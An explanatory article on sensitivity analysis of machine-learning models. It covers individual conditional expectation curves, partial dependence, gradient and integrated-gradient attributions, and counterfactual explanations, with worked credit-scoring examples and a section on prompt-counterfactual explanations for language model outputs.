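# Sensitivity analysis of machine-learning models: showing how a prediction depends on one feature

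## What it means to study a model one feature at a time

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, defines it in roughly those words and applies it mainly to computer simulations. In machine learning, the system is a trained model and the output is a prediction. The inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a case, such as income, age, blood pressure, or the number of open bank accounts. In the simplest analysis, an analyst changes one feature, records how the prediction changes, and plots the result as a curve.

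Nobody can read some models directly, so people want curves that show how a prediction depends on one feature. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) mentions credit scores, insurance risk and health status among the things that opaque models predict.

### A function too large to draw

A model with p features is a function f(x1, ..., xp). A learning algorithm produces this function from past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for one whose predictions come close to those outcomes, usually by making the average error on the training cases as small as it can. After training, the function is fixed, so the same feature values always give the same prediction, and the analyst can query the function as often as time allows without changing it.

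A linear model needs no curve to show how its prediction depends on one feature. In f = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bpxp, the coefficient b1 is the change in the prediction for each unit of x1, whatever the values of the other features. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no single number like this. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) call these models black boxes even when anyone can inspect their internal workings, because the workings are too complex for a person to follow.

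Drawing the whole function is not an option either. A function of one feature can be drawn as a line, and a function of two as a surface or a contour map. Friedman (2001) observed in *Greedy function approximation* that functions of more features are difficult to view. A plot of a model with twenty features would need twenty-one dimensions, one for each feature and one for the prediction. A table would also be impractical. With only ten values per feature, it would have 10^20 rows, and a computer that filled in a million rows a second would need about three million years to complete it.

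### Slices and averages

An analyst can study one feature of a twenty-feature model by holding the other nineteen fixed. The result is a slice, g(x1) = f(x1, c2, ..., cp), where the c's are the fixed values. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, give an example with a model that predicts ozone from wind and solar radiation. They fix solar radiation at 250 and plot predicted ozone against wind. When they lower radiation to 150 and then to 50, the dependence of ozone on wind weakens. The slice at 250 is therefore correct for that radiation level but a poor guide to the effect of wind in general. Also, only one observation near that slice has a wind value of about 20, so the right-hand end of the curve may be unreliable.

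The number of observations near a slice falls quickly as features are added. Hurley and colleagues took two real datasets, one on houses in Ames and one on decathlon results, each with 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables, and cut slices through 30 randomly chosen observations. On average, 16.0 observations lay near a slice in the Ames data and 8.2 in the decathlon data. In simulated data with independent variables, the figure was about one, the chosen observation itself. Real data have more observations near a slice because they cluster. Slices through the centres of clusters had 33.6 and 23.3 observations nearby, which is still few out of 2,000.

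The alternative is to average. The analyst sets x1 to some value in every case of the dataset, leaves the other features as they are, takes the mean of the resulting predictions, and repeats this for other values of x1. This is the idea behind Friedman's partial dependence plot. *Prosection views* (Furnas and Buja, 1994) treats projections and sections as the two general techniques for viewing high-dimensional objects. A projection flattens an object onto fewer dimensions, as a shadow does, while a section cuts through it at one place. Averaging a model over nineteen features is not a projection in this sense, but it loosely resembles one because it collapses the nineteen directions, and the resulting plot does not depend on any single setting of the other features.

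How much the averaging loses depends on the model. Friedman shows that if f is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on x1 and one that depends only on the other features, then every slice has the same shape and the average describes the role of x1 completely. The same holds for a product of two such parts. If neither condition holds, the average summarizes curves of different shapes. Friedman wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom depict a model comprehensively, though it often gives helpful clues. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) measures this limitation by comparing the averaged curve with the model's actual predictions, case by case. In one of its two worked examples, the plots are not enough to understand how the model behaves.

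### The model, the data and the world

Suppose a slice or an average of slices from a loan model rises with income. The curve supports a claim about the model, that it gives a better score when someone enters a higher income and leaves the rest of the form alone. It does not support the claim about the data that people with higher incomes have repaid more often in the past, or the claim about the world that an applicant would become more likely to repay if her income rose.

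Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the differences exact by defining what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant:

- To the model, a feature is irrelevant if some function of the other features gives the same prediction everywhere. No data enter into this definition.
- In the data, it is irrelevant if the outcome is statistically independent of it, either on its own or once all the other features are known. (A related, predictive version requires that the best achievable error stay the same without the feature.)
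- In the world, it is irrelevant if setting it to a different value by intervention would leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

In simple settings the definitions can agree. They differ when features depend on one another or when a hidden cause affects both a feature and the outcome. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually holds.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a feature can get credit for a prediction even when the model does not use it. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. They deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the features. The version that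 breaks the statistical links between features gave body mass index no credit, correctly, since the model does not use it. The version that keeps the links gave it some credit, because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and regard both as legitimate.

In Chen and colleagues' loan example, the goal is to explain the model itself. For each applicant in a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then reset the top-ranked features to the average, one after another, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking was true to the model than when it was true to the data. An applicant who wants a different decision from a bank needs to know about that bank's model. The test measures changes in the model's prediction, not whether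 the applicants would have repaid. In a second example, the goal was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40.

That result is useful for deciding which genes to test next, but it does not show that an association is causal. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) gives a short argument for why no summary of a model could show this. Suppose the outcome causes the feature, as an infection causes a fever. A model may predict infection from fever very well, and its curve will rise steeply, yet lowering the fever does not cure the infection. Better prediction does not prevent this kind of error. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) simulates a drug that lowers blood pressure. A regression on dose alone finds that pressure rises with dose,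 because it does not control for a common cause of the two. A regression on dose and the right additional variable recovers the true, falling line. A third regression, which also includes a variable that shares hidden causes with both dose and pressure, gets the direction wrong again, even though it fits the data best of the three.

The mistake often happens in the wording. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines applied business research in which researchers compute how a model's prediction varies with a feature, then write about how the outcome varies with it, typically without noting the change. For example, "raises the predicted risk" becomes "raises the risk", which is a claim about the world.

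"The model" can mean either a single fitted model or the learning algorithm behind it, a distinction made in the documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance. The same algorithm would have produced a somewhat different model from a different sample, so a curve from one trained model describes only that model. To learn how much the curve depends on the sample, the analyst has to retrain on different samples.

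### From designed experiments to partial dependence

Varying inputs to learn about a system is older than machine learning. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice from the design of laboratory and field experiments to experiments on computer models. Scholbeck and colleagues date the move to computer models to the 1970s and 1980s, when computing power became available.

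Part of the mathematics already existed. In 1948 Hoeffding published a decomposition that splits a function of many variables into simpler terms: a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair, and so on. In 1990 Sobol used such a decomposition to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. A year later Morris proposed a method for screening many inputs that needs less computation. It moves through the input space by changing one input at each step and records how the output changes. According to the editorial *Sensitivity analysis* (2021), a series of conferences that began in 1995 did the most to unite researchers from many disciplines into a community.

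Users of neural networks arrived at similar methods independently. Franceschini and colleagues (2019) sort the methods used in ecology into four families. One uses the network's internal weights, another uses partial derivatives, and a third perturbs each input over a range set by experience. The fourth, Lek's profile method, takes a slice by varying one input while holding the others at fixed values. According to the software documentation on RDocumentation, the method dates to a 1996 paper by Lek and colleagues and extends to any statistical model that can make predictions.

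Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in a 2001 paper on gradient boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by adding up many small decision trees. He needed a way to interpret the resulting model, and pointed out that the plot would work equally well for neural networks or any other black box. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) extended the plot by drawing a curve for each individual case.

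Scholbeck and colleagues argue that much of this was reinvention. They see interpretable machine learning as a form of sensitivity analysis and say the machine-learning community has not given the older field full credit. With partial dependence, they write, researchers redeveloped the decomposition into lower-dimensional terms that goes back to Hoeffding. Ablation analysis, which machine-learning researchers use to see which settings of a training procedure matter, closely resembles the older one-factor-at-a-time designs. Machine-learning researchers only recently took up measuring the importance of groups of features, decades after sensitivity analysts did.

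The position paper's mathematical argument is convincing, and its complaint is about more than credit. Sensitivity analysts have habits that machine learning could adopt, such as screening all inputs with a fast method before running one that needs more computation. But the two fields work under different conditions, as the paper acknowledges. An engineer can often query a simulation of a physical process at any combination of inputs and get a meaningful result. A machine-learning model learns from features that vary together, so it has little or no data in large regions of the feature space, and its predictions there reflect no real process. Among other things, machine learning can offer sensitivity analysts methods that cope with this problem.

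### Curves and scores, local and global

A sensitivity analysis can produce a curve for each feature or a single number, called an importance score. Friedman's paper has both. To compute the score, he squares the slope of the function with respect to the feature, averages the result over the data, multiplies by the feature's variance and takes the square root. Decision trees are step functions and have no useful slope, so for them he uses a measure based on how much each split reduces the error. For a linear function of uncorrelated features with equal variances, the score is proportional to the absolute value of the coefficient, so it doesn't show the sign. Friedman tested the tree version on a linear function of ten inputs whose coefficients grew steadily in size and alternated between positive and negative. It ranked the inputs correctly in all ten trials, but the scores didn't show which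 inputs raised the prediction and which lowered it.

Analysts use importance scores to choose which curves to draw. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from eleven other measurements, and gallium and zirconium scored as the most influential. Only the plots showed that the prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest level. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a feature's true importance, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

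Two literatures use the words "local" and "global" differently. Guidotti and colleagues use them to describe what a person understands, either the reasons for a specific decision or the whole logic of the model. In sensitivity analysis, they describe how much of the input space the analyst has examined. A local analysis examines one location in that space, and a global analysis varies all the inputs together over their distributions. A slice is a hybrid because it covers the full range of one feature but only a single setting of all the others.

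Varying one feature at a time leaves much of the input space unvisited. With three inputs, each varied from the centre of its range, the points visited lie inside an octahedron that fills one sixth of the cube of possible inputs. For n inputs the fraction is 1/n!, which is below one percent when n is five. Averaging over many cases reduces the problem by spreading the starting points across the data, but it merges the results from those points.

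Flat stretches are easy to misread for the same reason. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between a feature having no effect anywhere, having no effect near a given case, and having zero slope at a single point. For a smooth function, each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. The slope is zero at the top of a hump, for example, but the feature may matter a great deal on either side. Even a slice that is flat from end to end shows only that the feature makes no difference for a case with those values of the other features, and the next applicant's slice may be steep.

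## Changing one feature for one case

An applicant who wants to know how a model treats her needs a curve computed from her own record. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed at the values of one real case. *midr* (2025) calls a single such curve a ceteris paribus curve (Latin for "other things being equal") and uses "ICE plot" only for a chart of many curves.

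To draw the curve for one case and one feature:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as incomes from 10,000 to 70,000 in steps of 10,000.
2. Copy the case.
3. Put the first grid value into the copy and leave the other features alone.
4. Run the model on the altered copy and record the prediction.
5. Do the same for every other grid value, then plot the predictions against the values.

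In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein and colleagues draw a curve for every case, using every value of the feature that occurs in the data as their grid. With 1,000 cases, this can require a million predictions. A grid of 50 values requires only 50,000, but the curves lose some detail.

A feature with two values has a grid of two points. Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores for 156 trial patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, then switched the treatment in each patient's record. The predicted score hardly changed on average, but for individual patients it rose or fell by up to three points on the Hamilton depression scale, enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

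Curves for features with several categories need careful reading. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) plots predicted risk against type of chest pain, and some patients' curves jump between types 3 and 4. If the type numbers are only labels, the jump shows that predicted risk differs between the two types, but the slope of the line joining them has no meaning.

Only one point on each curve is a prediction for a real case, and Goldstein and colleagues mark it with a dot. The other points are predictions for invented cases, some of which may combine values that never occur together.

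### A credit decision

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, income in thousands and the number of missed payments:

z = −4 + 0.1 × income − missed payments

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The second formula turns z, which can be any number, into a value between 0 and 1. The lender approves the loan when p is at least 0.5, which happens when z is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment has z = −4 + 3 − 1 = −2 and p of about 0.12, so the lender refuses the loan.

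| Income (thousands) | p with one missed payment | p with no missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 70 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The middle column is the applicant's individual curve for income. It rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, and crosses 0.5 at an income of 50. The right-hand column is the curve for someone with no missed payments. It has the same shape but crosses 0.5 at 40, so in this model one missed payment offsets 10,000 of income.

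### Centred curves and slopes

A chart with hundreds of individual curves is hard to read, because they start at different heights and cover one another. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem. One remedy is to centre the curves. The analyst picks a reference value of the feature and subtracts each curve's prediction at that value from the whole curve, so that all the curves meet at zero. Goldstein and colleagues recommend using the lowest or highest observed value. If the lowest is used, each curve's height at the right-hand end is the change in the prediction between the feature's lowest and highest values. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, centre theirs at the mean instead.

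Another version plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. If all the curves have the same shape, their slopes coincide. Where the slopes differ, the effect of the feature depends on other features. A random forest's prediction changes in small steps as the feature varies, so Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before they estimate its slope.

They try all three plots on the well-known Boston housing dataset, using a random forest that predicts the median home price of a census district. The feature of interest is the age of the district's homes. The centred curves show that the predicted price rises with age in some districts and falls in others, with differences of up to about 14 percent of the whole range of prices. The average of the curves is almost flat, with perhaps a slight fall, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that age hardly matters. In the slope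 plot, the slopes are close to zero for every district below an age of about 60, and above it some are positive and others negative. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggests that older homes raise the predicted price in districts where homes have more rooms than the median, and lower it in the rest.

Palar and colleagues also use the curves to score each feature. They take the standard deviation of each curve, which measures how much the feature changes that case's prediction, and average it over all cases. A feature can therefore score highly even if it raises some predictions and lowers others.

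Probability curves can spread even when the features don't interact in z. In the credit example, income adds the same amount to z for everyone, yet at an income of 30 the slope of p is about 0.011 with one missed payment and 0.020 with none. The slopes differ because of the formula that converts z to p. The two curves would be parallel straight lines if plotted as z, so an analyst who sees probability curves fan out should check z before looking for an interaction.

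*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that differences between patients' curves can also come from noise, overfitting or limitations of the data. Goldstein and colleagues offer a visual test for this. They fit a model in which the feature has the same effect for every case, create artificial outcomes by adding shuffled errors to its predictions, retrain the original algorithm on those outcomes, and draw the curves. They repeat this 19 times and mix the real plot in with the 19 artificial ones. A viewer guessing at random would pick the real plot one time in twenty. The depression plot stands out clearly. A plot of predicted wine quality against acidity is much harder to pick out, so there is only modest evidence that the effect of acidity varies from wine to wine.

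When individual curves cross or fan out, many different formulas could have produced them, even if the spread is real. Parallel curves show that the feature's effect is additive over the cases and values plotted. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* argues that a family of individual curves does not indicate whether a model adds features or multiplies them, which is right for curves that cross or fan out but too strong for parallel ones.

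### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient of a model at a given case lists the model's slope with respect to each feature. It measures local sensitivity, which is how the prediction responds to a very small change in a feature. For the credit model, the slope with respect to income is 0.1 × p × (1 − p). At an income of 30 and one missed payment, this is about 0.0105 per thousand of income.

A straight line with that slope approximates the model well nearby. At an income of 31,000, the line and the model both give about 0.13. At an income of 50,000, the line gives 0.33 and the model gives 0.50. An applicant who used the line to find the income she needed to reach 0.50 would get about 66,000, which is 16,000 too high.

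The gradient misleads in a different way where the curve is nearly flat. With an income of 100 and one missed payment, p is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0007 per thousand. This small slope makes income seem not to matter, although the same applicant would be refused with an income of 30.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes this flattening in an image classifier. The network correctly labelled a picture "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. In a linear model, multiplying each input by its slope and adding up the results gives the whole prediction apart from a constant. For the fireboat, the sum was 0.000046. Scaling the picture's brightness down towards black showed that nearly all of the rise in the score happened below about a fifth of the original brightness, so the slope at full brightness was almost zero.

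Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each average by the feature's change from the baseline. These contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. For the credit applicant, take a baseline of no income and no missed payments, where p is 0.018. The method assigns +0.152 to income and −0.051 to the missed payment. The sum is 0.101, the difference between the baseline's 0.018 and the applicant's 0.119.

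That explains the score but not the refusal, because the applicant cannot tell from +0.152 and −0.051 that an income of 50 would have been enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this objection to importance weights in general. An applicant who is told that income and loan amount mattered most still does not know whether changing one of them would have been enough, or whether she would have been refused even if both had changed.

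### From the crossing point to a counterfactual

The point where the individual curve crosses the approval threshold shows that the lender would have approved your loan if your income had been 50,000 rather than 30,000 and everything else had been the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. Their example is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the applicant would have received at £45,000. They define a counterfactual as changing some variables while keeping all others constant. An individual curve is drawn the same way, with only one variable changed.

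A curve that doesn't cross the threshold is also informative. Removing the applicant's missed payment raises p only to 0.27, so the lender would have refused her even if she had never missed a payment. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) call such "even if" statements semi-factuals in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, and note that researchers have studied them much less than counterfactuals.

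The crossing point depends on the lender's decision rule as well as on the model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender might accept an applicant with a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. The rule would then compare expected profit with a threshold, so an analyst would have to plot expected profit instead of p.

Changing one feature is often not enough to change the decision. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and four missed payments, and no income in the lender's data exceeds 70. Raising her income to 70 brings p to only 0.27, and so does removing all four missed payments. But with an income of 60 and two missed payments, p reaches 0.5. Someone who looked only at her two individual curves, which both stay below 0.5, might conclude that nothing could have changed the decision.

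Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. Changing the original applicant's income to 40 and missed payments from one to zero meets this definition, because either change alone leaves p at 0.27. Changing income to 50 and missed payments to zero does not, because the income change is enough by itself.

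The original applicant now has two valid explanations, and the lender needs some way to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case that is closest to the real one. They minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, x′ the altered case, y′ the desired prediction and d the distance between the cases. They increase the weight λ until the prediction comes close enough to y′. To compute d, they divide the change in each feature by the typical spread of that feature in the data (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results. This tends to favour changes to a few features over small changes to many.

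Suppose the typical spread is 15,000 for income and one for missed payments. Raising income by 20,000 then gives a distance of 20/15, or 1.33, while raising it by 10,000 and removing the missed payment gives 10/15 + 1, or 1.67, so changing income alone gives the closer counterfactual. If the typical spread of incomes is only 5,000, the distances become 4 and 3, and changing both features is closer. If more than half of the applicants have missed no payments, the median absolute deviation of that feature is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

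An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance and race restricted to its two codes, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, an impossible value on a four-point scale. When they adjusted the distance for each feature's spread, the grade average rose only to 2.9, and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1.

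For the Black students in these examples, the counterfactual changed race as well, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that the predictions didn't depend on it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the ways the prediction depends on the inputs.

Searching over several features also takes far more computation. With 20 features and 50 grid values each, drawing every individual curve for one case takes 1,000 predictions. But 20 features have more than a million subsets, and each subset allows many combinations of values. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual. Fast algorithms exist for single decision trees and for models that, like the credit model, compare a weighted sum with a threshold. For common neural networks and ensembles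 of trees, the problem is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast in every case.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for these models with yes-or-no features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are worst-case results, and the question remains largely open for continuous features such as income. In practice, developers use search methods that find a valid counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Artelt and colleagues consider that acceptable for many purposes. But an applicant who is told she needed 20,000 more income cannot assume that no smaller change would have worked, unless someone has checked.

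### Pixels, words and prompts

Individual curves suit tables because each column means something by itself and has a range of sensible values. The input to the fireboat network is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An analyst could draw a curve for the red value of one pixel, but it would usually be nearly flat, and few readers could use it.

Changing many pixels at once can produce a counterfactual that is valid but explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues note that algorithms can already find the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. The new picture typically looks the same to a person, because the search changes many pixels very slightly and ends just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that researchers need a better way to describe what real images are like before counterfactuals can reliably explain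 image classifiers.

Time series are easier because each variable still has a name and a scale, although one past value rarely matters much by itself. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) computes individual curves over windows of past values. According to the paper, substituting constant values can create inputs unlike any in the training data.

With text, an analyst can remove a word and see how the prediction changes. Words have no natural grid of values along which to plot a curve, since there is no series of steps from "horrible" to "pleasant". Neural networks do convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, but a single number in such a list has no meaning for a reader.

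Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, apply this idea to language models, which produce text rather than a single score and give different text on each run of the same prompt. They therefore run the prompt many times, use a separate classifier to rate each output for a property such as toxicity, and combine the ratings into one score. Then they mask a word or sentence of the prompt with underscores and repeat the process. An explanation is a smallest set of words or sentences whose masking moves the score past a chosen threshold.

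In the introductory example, GPT-2, an early language model, was asked 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. Removing the word "horrible" made the average positive, though many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the average tone. A user who wanted to avoid very negative stories altogether would need a different threshold and might get a different explanation.

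In the main experiments, Goethals and colleagues had two small open models, OLMo and one from the Llama family, write articles from news headlines. They then looked for the headline words that led to articles a classifier rated as right-leaning. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model produced a right-leaning article in eight of ten runs. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced this to zero, but masking "to" reduced it almost as far, to one. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced it to three, and so did masking "accusation" and "after" together.

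The word "to" has no obvious connection to politics. OLMo's fall from eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance, so the model may really be that sensitive to wording. Llama's falls to three are less certain, because they are based on only ten runs. If the true rate for the unchanged headline were 60 percent, ten runs would produce three or fewer right-leaning articles about one time in twenty by chance. The algorithm also tests every word in the headline, which makes it more likely that at least one word will show such a fall by chance.

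A follow-up test gives better evidence that the method finds words that affect the model's output. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in the explanations, relative to how often they appeared in the headlines, and picked 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4 percent.

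A similar test on toxic output was less convincing. Prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic text 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for prompts built from any words in the worst prompts. With 100 prompts in each group, chance could easily explain that difference.

The explanations averaged little more than one word for political leaning and toxicity, so changing one part of the input was usually enough. They averaged about two sentences for the tone of stories written from longer prompts. One prompt contained the claims, in separate sentences, that any infringement on dog ownership is immoral and that any coercion against a person's dog is immoral. OLMo's explanation required masking both sentences together.

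## Averaging the individual curves: partial dependence

Averaging the individual curves of every case in a dataset gives the partial dependence (PD) curve, which describes the model as a whole.

Write x1 for the feature of interest and X_others for the remaining features. Friedman defined partial dependence as

PD(x1) = E[f(x1, X_others)]

where E is the expected value over the marginal distribution of X_others, meaning the distribution these features have in the whole population, whatever the value of x1. With N cases, the estimate is

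(1/N) × [f(x1, others of case 1) + ... + f(x1, others of case N)]

Each term is the height of one case's individual curve at x1, so the estimate is the mean of the individual curves. It has some sampling error because it averages over N cases instead of the whole population.

Friedman also considered averaging only over cases that have a given value of x1, but pointed out that this mixes the effect of x1 with the effects of other features correlated with it. PD avoids this mixing, but when features are strongly correlated, it relies on predictions for cases unlike any in the data.

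In the credit model from the previous section, suppose half of the lender's applicants have one missed payment and half have none. At an income of 30 (in thousands), the model predicts 0.12 for the first group and 0.27 for the second, so the PD is 0.19. The PD rises to 0.38 at an income of 40 and 0.62 at 50, crossing the approval threshold of 0.5 at 45. But applicants with no missed payments cross the threshold at 40, and those with one cross it at 50. Finding the income a particular applicant would have needed therefore requires her individual curve rather than the PD curve.

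Averaging can also make a model look less sensitive than it is. Suppose half of the applicants have no missed payments and half have four. Each group's curve has a maximum slope of 0.025 per thousand, one at an income of 40 and the other at 80, but the average never rises faster than about 0.013 per thousand. Plotting z instead of p avoids this problem, because the average then has the same slope as every individual curve. Friedman's plots for classification models use a score of this kind.

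### One prediction per case per grid value

In a paper on *pdp*, a software package for the R language, Greenwell (2017) warns that this averaging can take a lot of computation. For each grid value of each feature, the model has to make a prediction for every case in an altered copy of the dataset.

Greenwell's example uses the Boston housing data, which has 506 districts and 446 different values for the average number of rooms. Computing one curve at every value takes 446 passes over the data, or 225,676 predictions. A grid of 20 values would take 10,120. Greenwell recommends a coarser grid, either evenly spaced or placed at chosen quantiles, and says the results are still very reasonable. The program can also compute different grid values on different processors, since the calculations are independent. Friedman suggested using only a sample of the cases.

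The same method works for two features at once and gives a surface instead of a curve. With 20 values per feature, the grid has 400 points, and each point takes a full pass over the data.

Another R package, plotmo, has a default that takes less computation. It draws a single slice with every other numeric feature held at its median, and its documentation calls this "a poor man's partial dependence plot". For a model without interactions, the slice has the same shape as the PD curve.

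### Additive models

PD recovers a feature's own contribution when the model is additive. Suppose f(x) = g(x1) + h(x_others). Then

PD(x1) = E[g(x1) + h(X_others)]

= g(x1) + E[h(X_others)]

The last term doesn't contain x1, so it is a constant, and the PD curve is g shifted up or down by that constant. The proof doesn't require the features to be independent, because x1 is a fixed number in the expectation and only the other features vary.

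For a product, f(x) = g(x1) × h(x_others), the same steps give PD(x1) = g(x1) × E[h(X_others)]. This is an equally complete description, as Friedman treats it, only if h has the same sign for all cases. If h is positive for some cases and negative for others, the two groups' predictions move in opposite directions as x1 changes. If h averages zero, the PD curve is flat whatever the shape of g.

You can check whether an additive model is good enough by comparing its error with that of a more flexible model. Friedman did this by varying the size of the trees in his boosted models. A tree with two leaves splits on only one feature, so a sum of such trees cannot contain interactions. He used 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area to predict income from 13 other answers. With two-leaf trees, the average error was 60 percent of the error from always guessing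 the best single value. With 21-leaf trees it was 59 percent, so allowing interactions barely reduced the error. He plotted the PD curves of the additive model, which show each feature's complete contribution to that model. The curve for age peaks at 45 to 54.

In his garnet data, the same change in tree size reduced the error from 58 to 46 percent. Interactions matter there, so one-feature curves leave out part of what the model has learned.

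The comparison is necessary because, as *Peeking Inside the Black Box* points out, a PD curve alone doesn't show whether the model is additive.

### A flat average of steep curves

Goldstein and colleagues constructed an example in which the average hides nearly everything. The outcome is

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

The term 1[X3 ≥ 0] equals 1 when X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When X3 is negative, the slope of Y in X2 is −5. When X3 is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. Each situation covers half of the cases, and X1 averages zero, so

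PD(x2) = 0.2 × 0 + x2 × (−5 + 10 × ½) = 0

for every value of x2. The curve is perfectly flat.

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from this formula and fitted a boosted tree model that could represent interactions among all three features. The model's PD curve suggested no meaningful relationship between X2 and the prediction, but the individual curves were nearly straight lines, some rising and others falling.

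The PD curve for X3 is also flat, because X2 averages zero. Only the PD curve for X1 slopes, yet X1's term accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variance of Y, excluding noise. Ranking the features by the steepness of their PD curves would therefore put the least important one first.

Goldstein and colleagues rightly call the conclusion that X2 doesn't matter "plainly wrong", though the flat curve is still a correct average. Raising X2 by the same amount in every case would leave the mean prediction unchanged. That could be all a planner needs to know about a measure that applies to everyone, but it doesn't help with any single case, because every case has a slope of +5 or −5.

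The effects cancel exactly only if the cases are evenly split. If 70 percent of the cases had X3 at zero or above, the PD curve would have a slope of +2, which looks like a modest positive effect but is wrong for every case. This is probably the more common danger, since people are less likely to question a gently rising curve than a flat one. The slope could be anything from −5 to +5, depending on the mix of cases. A PD curve therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model, so two banks that used the same model on different customers could get different curves.

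Goldstein and colleagues also found partial cancellation in models of real data. They trained a neural network to predict the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The PD curve rises in a straight line with pH, but the predicted score falls over much of the pH range for many low-alcohol wines. In a random forest that predicts diabetes, the average curve rises clearly with skin thickness, a proxy for obesity. Many people's individual curves stay flat, while others rise much more than the average.

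### Faster computation for tree models

For decision trees, Friedman found a shortcut that doesn't use the data once the model is trained. The program starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. Where the tree splits on the feature of interest, the program follows the branch that fits the grid value. Where the tree splits on another feature, the program follows both branches and divides the weight according to the share of training cases that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves the program reaches.

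The shortcut is only an approximation. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 50 with low incomes and 50 with high incomes. Forty of the low earners and ten of the high earners have missed a payment. A tree gives these predictions:

| | Missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Half of all applicants have missed a payment, so the exact PD for a low income is (0.1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.20. If the tree splits on income first, the shortcut uses the shares among low earners, 80 and 20 percent, and gives 0.14. If the tree splits on missed payments first, the shortcut gives 0.20. Yet the two trees make identical predictions for every applicant. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) mentions this inconsistency and offers a fast method that can compute the exact value.

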